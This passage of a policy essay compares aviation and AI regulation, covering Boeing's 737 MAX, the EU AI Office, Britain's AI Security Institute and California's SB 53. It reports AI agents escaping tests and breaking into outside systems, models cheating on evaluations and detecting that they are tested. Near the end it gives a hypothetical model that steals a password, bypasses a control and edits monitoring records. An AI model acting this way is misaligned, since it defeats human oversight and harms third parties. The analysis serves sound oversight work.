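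Either a better safety culture or a better law might have brought these warnings to the FAA. No rule required Boeing to disclose the result of the 10-second test, and the committee accepted that in some cases the delegates broke no rule by staying silent. It called for a legal duty to disclose such results, a modest change that would not have depended on anyone's attitude to safety.

The FAA also failed to piece together the information it had. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the agency was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but that Boeing had scattered the information across many documents and given it to separate groups of officials. Some of the main documents never described MCAS's extension to low speeds. The reviewers believed that if the FAA's specialists had fully understood MCAS, the agency would probably have demanded a special analysis. That analysis would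 probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose.

The reviewers put at least as much weight on missing information as on the FAA's limited experience, although PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) summed up the review as finding that the agency lacked the expertise to understand the system. They did criticise the agency's inexperience, and noted that it had very few specialists in how people interact with machines. But even an expert cannot assess a final design without seeing it, and an official with little experience may not know that a document is missing.

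Knowledgeable staff also need managers who listen to them. The House committee reported cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts, including one over lightning protection on the Boeing 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff in 2020, 49 per cent of respondents believed that nobody would address safety concerns or incidents.

### The two crashes

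On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. On the next flight the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. They did so and landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log, but did not mention the stabiliser or the switches used to cut its power.

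The next morning the same aircraft took off with a new crew as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people. A working alert might have told the crew that the two sensors disagreed. Boeing had discovered in August 2017 that this alert did not work on most MAX aircraft, but a delegate agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. By the time of the crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. These aircraft did not match their certificate, because the approved design included the alert. As of September 2020, the FAA had not penalised Boeing for the mismatch.

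On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual explaining how to respond if the stabiliser moved by itself. In December Boeing briefed the agency on how it had developed and certified MCAS, and the MAX kept flying. On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading activated MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa and killed all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

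A lack of information explains the first crash better than the second. By early 2019 the FAA knew much more about MCAS and had the power to ground the aircraft, but it still relied on pilots to cope with the fault. Some commentators blamed the airlines and their crews, with some reason in Lion Air's case, where the photographs meant to document a mechanic's repair showed a different aircraft. But both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, and a safely designed aircraft should survive one bad sensor.

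### The law of 2020 and what followed

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The act required the FAA to pay more attention to human factors, to train its own experts in them, and to issue a rule making manufacturers run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling hazards. The FAA also appointed an independent team of specialists in aircraft safety, systems and flight tests to evaluate the redesigned MCAS, according to its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

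Boeing had resisted compulsory safety management, telling the FAA in 2009 that it expected only small benefits and would prefer a voluntary approach. It promised to adopt a safety management system in a 2015 legal settlement, and in 2020 the FAA accepted that the system in Boeing's commercial aircraft business met the required standards. Boeing made larger changes after the crashes. The board set up a safety committee, the company opened a confidential channel for reporting concerns, and in 2021 it separated the management of the delegates from the design engineers.

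The act also required an expert panel to examine how well this worked. In February 2024, the FAA published the panel's report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews, read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys. It made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Koenig (2024) reported for the Associated Press that the panel saw a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers, and that employees who check aircraft doubted they could raise problems without retaliation.

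The panel found that Boeing's written procedures followed the international and American standards but that many employees did not understand their part in them. Boeing counted how many people completed its safety training but did not measure whether they had learned anything. The reorganisation of 2021 had made it harder to punish a delegate, but managers could still do so through pay and decisions about layoffs. A product safety measure accounted for only about 4 per cent of executives' annual bonuses for 2022.

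Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the panel gave weight to whether employees knew terms such as "Just Culture", and an engineer can be careful without knowing them. The doubts about retaliation matter more because they affect whether people report faults. The gap between documents and practice also matters more. The FAA had accepted Boeing's system in 2020, but more than three years later the panel could not find objective evidence of a commitment to safety that matched Boeing's description. This is close to the failure that sceptics of regulation alone predict, in which a company satisfies the regulator on paper.

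AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* notes that a door plug, which fills an unused doorway, came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight on 5 January 2024, while the panel was at work. The panel did not investigate individual accidents, but it wrote that quality problems that became public during its review had increased its concern. In a statement that spring, the Senate Commerce Committee called for "a real SMS with teeth", meaning a binding rule on safety management systems.

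The FAA issued that rule in April 2024. In September, in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), it agreed with all 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, and committed to tracking each one. A year later it let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft, a job the FAA had taken over in 2019. The agency therefore still delegates some of this work, but under closer supervision. Someone would have to repeat the panel's interviews to find out whether workers now find it safer to speak up, since the FAA's agreement with the recommendations is not evidence that they do.

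### What the safety record proves

Defenders of delegation can point to aviation's safety record. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review put the five-year average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. U.S. airlines had had one accidental passenger death in more than ten years. The reviewers credited much of this safety to certification, and the FAA had been delegating certification work throughout that period. On this view, the MAX was a terrible exception, and the right response is to repair delegation rather than abandon it.

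This is a good argument against abolishing delegation. An agency that did all the work itself would need many more experts, and it would have to hire them from the same small pool as the manufacturers. The record is less reassuring about new designs, because most flights use aircraft whose faults have had years to come to light. The average is therefore weak evidence that a regulator can find a dangerous fault before the first passengers board.

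The record also depends on what happens after an accident. Investigators recover flight data, publish their findings and compare one crash with another, and a regulator can ground every aircraft of that type within days. Confidential reporting schemes add information about near misses. Even so, the warning from the Lion Air aircraft's second-to-last flight did not reach the next crew, and what investigators learned from the first crash did not prevent the second.

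### How far an AI regulator could copy the FAA

Amodei's plan avoids one weakness of the American system, because the people who test a model would not work for its developer. But outside testers would still depend on the developer to tell them about late changes and worrying results, as the FAA depended on Boeing. The power to block a release would be of little use if the testers had assessed an earlier version of the model.

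AI regulators would also have less to work with than aviation regulators. Aviation has settled tests, such as flying an aircraft close to a stall, and agreed limits on how likely a hazardous failure may be. Boeing misused such standards in its calculations, but outside reviewers could identify the mistake because the standards existed. There is no agreed way to calculate the probability that a frontier model will help someone make a biological weapon. Aviation's rules also draw on decades of accident investigations, while the record of serious AI incidents is short.

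Without that experience, it is hard to know which requirements to write. Drawing on Anthropic's own voluntary framework, Amodei warns that a fixed list of safety requirements can take up nearly all of a company's effort while missing some of the largest risks. Something similar happened at Boeing, where the Joint Authorities Technical Review found engineers who focused on individual requirements without necessarily understanding the safety reasons for them.

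The hardest feature of aircraft certification to copy for AI is a design that stays fixed after approval. A manufacturer needs permission to change a certified aircraft, whereas an AI developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools within days of a test. An AI regulator would have to decide which changes require a new assessment. The FAA had decades of practice at this, but its guidance on when a modified aircraft needed an entirely new certificate focused on large structural changes and did not count software changes as substantial.

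Amodei compares AI at its current stage to aircraft and accepts that the comparison may not hold for long. Amodei thinks the most powerful systems may soon be more like nuclear material that could be made into a weapon, which might call for stricter rules. Aviation regulators have learned much of what they know from crashes, each of which killed at most a few hundred people. If the first serious AI accident could be far larger, a regulator could not safely rely on learning from accidents.

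## The European Union and the United Kingdom: legal powers compared with technical expertise

The FAA had the power to refuse the 737 MAX a certificate but did not fully understand the aircraft it approved. A regulator needs both legal power and technical expertise, and the European Union and the United Kingdom have each built up one of the two. The European Union can demand a developer's documents, test its models, fine it and take a model off the market, but the office that holds these powers has few technical staff. The United Kingdom has one of the largest teams of AI testers in any government, but no law lets that team stop a release.

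### What the AI Act requires of the largest models

Most of the EU's AI Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. Under the act, the company that offers such a model in the EU is its provider, wherever the company is based. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

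The act places stricter duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models advanced enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Ten thousand chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. A provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may add models below the threshold to the group.

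Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these risks, which include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

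The threshold counts only the computing power used to build a model. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that an AI agent's measured ability also depends on how much computing power testers let it use during a task. A model just under the threshold could therefore outperform one above it if its users pay for longer runs. The Commission can designate such a model, but it must first become aware of the model's ability.

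### The Code of Practice and its measure on culture

The act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies may sign the code and follow it to show that they comply with the act, but those that do not sign must show compliance by other means. The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk.

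That chapter is a management-based rule of the kind the US Department of Agriculture adopted for meat plants. The developer writes a safety framework, decides in advance how much risk it will accept, evaluates the model against that standard, and reports the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The code generally calls for independent outside evaluators as well. It also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, such as two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

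Under the code, signatories should also promote a "healthy risk culture", and the code lists signs that would count as evidence of one. In such a company, leaders explain the safety framework to staff, and employees can challenge decisions about risk. Risk assessors have enough independence and the right incentives to do their work honestly. In anonymous surveys, staff say they are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so. People use the internal reporting channels, and managers act on the reports. The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against anyone who takes a concern about systemic risk to the authorities.

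This is more specific than most developers' own safety frameworks, which barely cover risk culture. It also resembles what nuclear regulators look for. The staff surveys would be as hard to interpret as the one at Davis-Besse. Evidence that managers acted on reports is more useful, because an official can pick one report and follow it through the company.

According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. xAI's signature is some evidence that companies are more willing to make voluntary commitments when there is a law behind them, because xAI did not join the industry's own safety body, which had no such law behind it.

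### What became enforceable in August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them during the first year. The AI Office used that year for what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which developers gave it information and discussed how they assess and reduce risk. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. It can request information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

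The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A company can also be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

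The Office plans to use dialogue before penalties. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, officials call the dialogues their "first tool of choice" and expect to use the new powers where dialogue is not sufficient. Developers tend to explain more to officials who are not building a case against them, which helps an office that is still learning, but this approach also exposes the office to regulatory capture.

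A few days before the powers took effect, the EU amended the act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

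The amendments did not delay the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, and they expanded its responsibilities. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems that developers build on their own models, such as a frontier developer's chatbot or coding agent.

### The first enforcement

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler thinks understated them. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

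In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Reuters reported in Foo that the Commission was already talking to both companies about the incidents on 31 July (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In September, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and noted that the Commission could recall a model in an extreme case, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) on the German site KIberblick.

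In October the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, did not name the companies but said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

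Both incidents happened during tests, so the AI Act may not cover them. The act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this exemption includes the incidents. The exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", but the act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. An agent that enters another company's servers has reached the real world, but an escape does not fit that definition well. Developers that signed the code have promised to manage risk before and after release, so the Commission might rely on that promise. If the lawyers are right, however, the act does not cover some of the times when a model is most dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw this problem in 2023, when they called for rules to cover development as well as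 use.

In late November 2026, the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, and civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). No other enforcement was on public record. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had called for early use of the powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

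Politics may slow the Commission as much as law does. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Almost every frontier developer is American, so ordering the withdrawal of a leading model would be a diplomatic decision as well as a technical one.

### The AI Office's staff

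A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 on the AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen, in an earlier reply to the European Parliament, put the safety unit at over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The small difference may be due to dates or definitions. The Commission has proposed 38 additional enforcement posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

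The safety team is slightly smaller than the FAA office that struggled to oversee one company, Boeing, and it has to monitor every frontier developer that sells in Europe. Its work also requires expertise in several unrelated subjects. A cybersecurity expert can investigate how an agent escaped from a test, but may not be able to judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a pathogen.

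Outside experts fill some of the gaps. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent specialists advises the Office and can formally alert it to a risk, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, has become the Office's lead scientific adviser. These experts bring knowledge that the Office could not afford to hire full time, but they cannot replace permanent staff who read every report from a developer and remember what the last one claimed. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, summarised in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

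### The British institute

Unlike the EU, the British government hired technical experts before it had decided on any law. In 2023 it created a taskforce on frontier AI with £100 million of initial funding and recruited researchers from universities and AI companies. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and more than 100 technical staff about a year later. By then its budget was roughly £66 million a year, several times what CAISI, its American counterpart, had in 2026.

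By early 2024, AISI had begun testing models before their release. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft give it access voluntarily, under agreements or working arrangements. Its researchers set a model tasks in areas such as hacking and biology and try to defeat its safeguards. They share their findings with the developer and publish many of them. They have also attacked the systems that companies use to monitor their own models, which goes beyond what most product regulators do.

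AISI's tests of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026, show what such an institute can find. AISI rated the model among the strongest it had tested on hacking tasks, and only the second to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks from beginning to end. It also reportedly found a universal jailbreak, a single attack that gets past the model's safeguards for many kinds of forbidden request. The two findings matter more together, because safeguards are most important in a model that could do real damage without them. AISI could give OpenAI this information, but it could not order the company to fix the safeguards or delay the launch.

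AISI's expertise did not prevent a failure in its own testing. During a routine test of hacking ability in 2026, AI agents under its supervision took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI reported the incident publicly, described the changes it was making to its security, and in October published an investigation of why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a software supply-chain attack. This openness is a good sign about the institute's safety culture, but the incident also means that some of the best-informed testers in any government had misjudged how well they could contain the models.

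### The argument over a British AI bill

Before it won the 2024 general election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's legislative plans, repeated the aim but announced no bill, and none followed. A parliamentary committee called for a bill in September 2026.

On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, chose to pursue an international agreement first. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* that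 Burnham had indicated such principles should come before a dedicated British law.

There are reasonable grounds for this order. Britain is a small market for the mostly American developers, and a company that disliked British rules could release its models there later or not at all. Even if Britain kept a model out, someone abroad could use it to harm people in Britain. AISI also gets much of its information because companies trust it, and their engineers might become more guarded if a bad result could lead to a penalty. INPO, the nuclear industry's peer reviewer, keeps its reports confidential for a similar reason.

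The case for a bill is that developers may stop cooperating voluntarily when Britain most needs them to. A developer has little to lose by cooperating on a test that it expects to pass. If a test threatened to delay a major product, the developer could give AISI less time, an older version of the model, or no access. AISI can respond only with publicity, while INPO's reviewers have the support of insurers and the NRC. A short law guaranteeing access before release would deal with this problem and leave all other decisions, including detailed standards, for later. Britain could pass it without waiting for the G20, whose members are unlikely to agree quickly on anything enforceable.

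### Why governments know less than developers

Governments cannot match what developers pay. AISI has advertised technical posts at between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, which is generous for the British civil service. In 2025, Anthropic advertised research scientist posts in San Francisco with a base salary of more than $300,000, plus shares. Some people accept the lower pay because they want to work on safety or in public service, but a government that relies on them may lose them and their knowledge after a few years.

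Until August 2026, the European Commission relied on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. In negotiations before that date, OpenAI offered access to its newest model and Anthropic made no similar offer, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. Anthropic did offer its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency. The AI Office can now require access. Even so, outsiders who can query a finished model see much less than the staff who trained it, who have the training records and earlier versions and have often used the model for months.

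Few outsiders get to examine AI companies' confidential evidence, and secrecy limits what they can tell anyone else. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined confidential evidence on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, and publication could even worsen the race that regulators want to slow, but without the evidence legislators cannot check METR's conclusions. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls the redactions irresponsible and notes that OpenAI has published much more about how AI performs in its own research.

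The METR study also found that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to put it together. A regulator with complete access would have faced the same uncertainty. Boeing had a test result that would have alarmed the FAA, but on some questions about frontier AI, nobody has yet produced the result a regulator would need.

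Better tests would help, but the existing ones are becoming less reliable as models improve. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Cheating may make a score a poor measure of the skill being tested. In another experiment, AISI placed an AI agent in a sealed test environment, but the agent still identified the institute and one of the human operators. A model that can do this might also behave better because it detects that it is being watched.

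Hard tests are also expensive. To know how difficult a task is for people, evaluators have to pay people to attempt it. If two specialists each attempt 50 tasks that take 32 hours each, they will need 3,200 hours, and the whole set may be too easy for newer models within a year.

### Ways to narrow the gap

Nearly everyone recommends more staff, and the proposed 38 posts would roughly double the AI Office's safety team if all of them went there. Touzet would also have the existing staff concentrate on the few companies that develop the most capable models. This makes sense for an office with about 35 people working on enforcement, but a smaller or newer developer might get little attention until its model had already caused trouble. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released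 four to seven months earlier. A regulator that watched only the leading companies would therefore have little time before others had similar abilities.

Governments can also share the work. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and it tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI. An international network of such institutes compares methods, and Britain and Germany agreed in June 2026 to cooperate on AI safety. This cooperation would not give AISI legal powers, but the AI Office could use British methods in tests it can legally demand. Because the two bodies complement each other, a formal arrangement between them would probably improve European oversight more in the short term than a large recruitment drive by either.

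Reports from company insiders cost regulators less than testing models. The AI Office has opened a secure channel through which people who work with AI providers can report possible violations, and a separate one for businesses that build products on other companies' models. Such a channel might have carried Boeing employees' warnings about MCAS to the FAA, but employees will use one only if they trust that the company cannot find out or retaliate. Officials must also understand the reports well enough to recognize which are urgent.

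### Eighteen months and five doublings

Rules also take time to write, and the technology changes meanwhile. METR measures this change by estimating an AI model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model is predicted to complete half of the time. Length here means how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, estimate the length of each, and fit a curve to the model's successes and failures.

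*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that the time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that trend continues and a regulator takes 18 months to write a rule, the horizon will double five times in that period, making it 32 times as long. METR put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks. Thirty-two times that is 864 hours, or nearly 22 weeks of full-time work.

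The result depends heavily on the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent under every alternative method tried. An error of 10 per cent in the 3.6 months would put the factor between about 23 and 47. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, which would mean a factor of only about 5 over 18 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, or a factor of about 14, and two new models then exceeded that trend as well. A government that had planned its timetable around the first estimate would have needed a new timetable within three months.

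Equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty, so a 32-fold increase does not mean that models become 32 times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The individual horizons are also uncertain. METR (2026) warned in January that its error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction. It added that horizons on tasks that require operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks.

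AI performance lags further behind in ordinary work. Naam compared forecasts based on METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the forecasts implied time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's data showed and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference may come from how Naam estimated the horizons and from real tasks that nobody could have completed, as Naam discusses. But METR also found a weakness in the models when it added tasks that call for judgement. The models designed no new evaluations that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

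A time horizon does not measure risk. The chance that a model helps someone attack a hospital depends on the model's safeguards, who can use it, what they want and how well the hospital has protected itself. Defenders can use the same model to find and repair weaknesses, so risk could grow more slowly than the horizon. Risk could also jump while the horizon stays the same, for example if a company connected an existing model to the internet or a thief published its weights. A model that completes a dangerous task half of the time may be of little use to a business but good enough for a criminal who can try again.

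The calculation does show that the evidence behind a rule can be badly out of date by the time the rule applies. If officials decide in the first month that a model needs no special safeguards because it cannot carry out a cyberattack that takes an expert a week, that may no longer be true well before the eighteenth month. Rules that name a particular test or ability are the most likely to become outdated. A general duty to assess and reduce serious risks lasts longer. Lawmakers agreed the AI Act's duty in 2024, two years before agents broke into other companies' systems, and it was broad enough to include loss of control.

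The act also lets the Commission amend the threshold of 10^25 operations without sending the whole act back through the legislature. To use that power well, the Commission will need staff who can tell when the threshold no longer identifies the dangerous models.

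## California's frontier AI law: rules built on what companies disclose

Many leading AI developers are based in California, so the state can regulate them without waiting for Congress. Its main law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow those published practices, and report serious incidents to the state. SB 53 does not give any state agency the European Commission's power to test a model or take it off the market.

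### The bill that failed

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after a much stricter bill, SB 1047, failed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes SB 1047's provisions. The bill would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million. It would have regulated companies that run large computing clusters as well as developers, given developers 72 hours to report an incident, and included a "kill switch" provision for shutting a model down completely. Under the text before the California Legislature, developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and the state's Attorney General could have demanded the full audit report.

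Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found this too burdensome. The industry fought the bill, and eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening in a state matter (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, although it keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and is therefore open to the same objection. The bills differ mainly in how much they require of developers.

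After the veto, Newsom asked three academic leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, for advice on how to regulate AI. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) in June 2025. The report endorsed no particular bill. It started from how little anyone outside the companies knew, because the science of evaluating AI was immature and developers had not agreed on what to disclose. It therefore called for early laws that would produce evidence for later ones.

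They called their approach "trust but verify". Companies would use their own expertise to manage risk but would have to publish what they did, and others would need ways to check it. To allow such checks, the report recommended protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluations with legal protection for the evaluators, and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

SB 53 relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they disclose. According to CSIS, legislators added a requirement to hire outside evaluators in July 2025 but removed it from the final text. The law also gives evaluators no legal protection of their own. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

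### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a compute threshold ten times as high as the European one. The ten thousand chips that would reach the EU's threshold in 29 days would need about 290 days to reach California's. The count includes both the first training run and later training, such as fine-tuning. Any company that has trained or begun training a model above the threshold must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

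Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies these are. CSIS used estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which had identified only three models above the threshold by May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, because developers seldom publish how much computing power they use. The state's Department of Technology must advise every year from January 2027 whether the definitions need updating. Only the legislature can change them, whereas the European Commission can amend its threshold itself.

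A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model's abilities could be dangerous, what it does in response, whether and how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

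The law covers more of what happens inside a company than the EU's AI Act does. Developers must say how they manage the risks of models that only their own staff use, and must send the state a summary of any assessments of those risks, normally every three months. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades human control.

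Under SB 53, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework. The EU can impose far larger penalties. SB 53 sets no penalty for releasing a dangerous model if the developer reported honestly and did everything it promised in its framework.

### One incident, from the engineer to the state

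Suppose that a large developer uses an unreleased model to maintain its own software, and a security control blocks the model's task. The model copies an administrator's password, gets past the control, and edits the monitoring records to make its access look routine, but nobody is hurt.

An engineer is the first to notice that two sets of records disagree. Recognising this as more than a software fault takes expertise that, at this stage, only people inside the company have. The engineer then has to be willing to tell someone, perhaps a week before a launch.

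SB 53 gives whistleblowers less protection than its supporters wanted. It protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains software may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this narrow definition to late amendments. SB 1047 would have included contractors and subcontractors. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, but it protects people who report legal violations, and a frightening result in a company's monitoring records may not involve one.

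Covered employees can report a serious danger to the Attorney General, federal authorities or their managers, even if the company has broken no law. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, though it depends on employees choosing to use it. Developers must give anyone who uses the channel monthly updates and share the reports with directors and senior officers every quarter.

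Next, the company must decide whether the event is one of four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two of them, theft of a model's weights and loss of control, count only if someone is injured or killed. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The imaginary case could fit only the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Experts could easily disagree about that last condition, and the people who decide work for the company that would have to report.

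If a company decides that an event is a critical safety incident, it has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A long internal argument over whether the event qualifies could delay the report further, because the company can say it had not discovered a critical safety incident until the argument was over.

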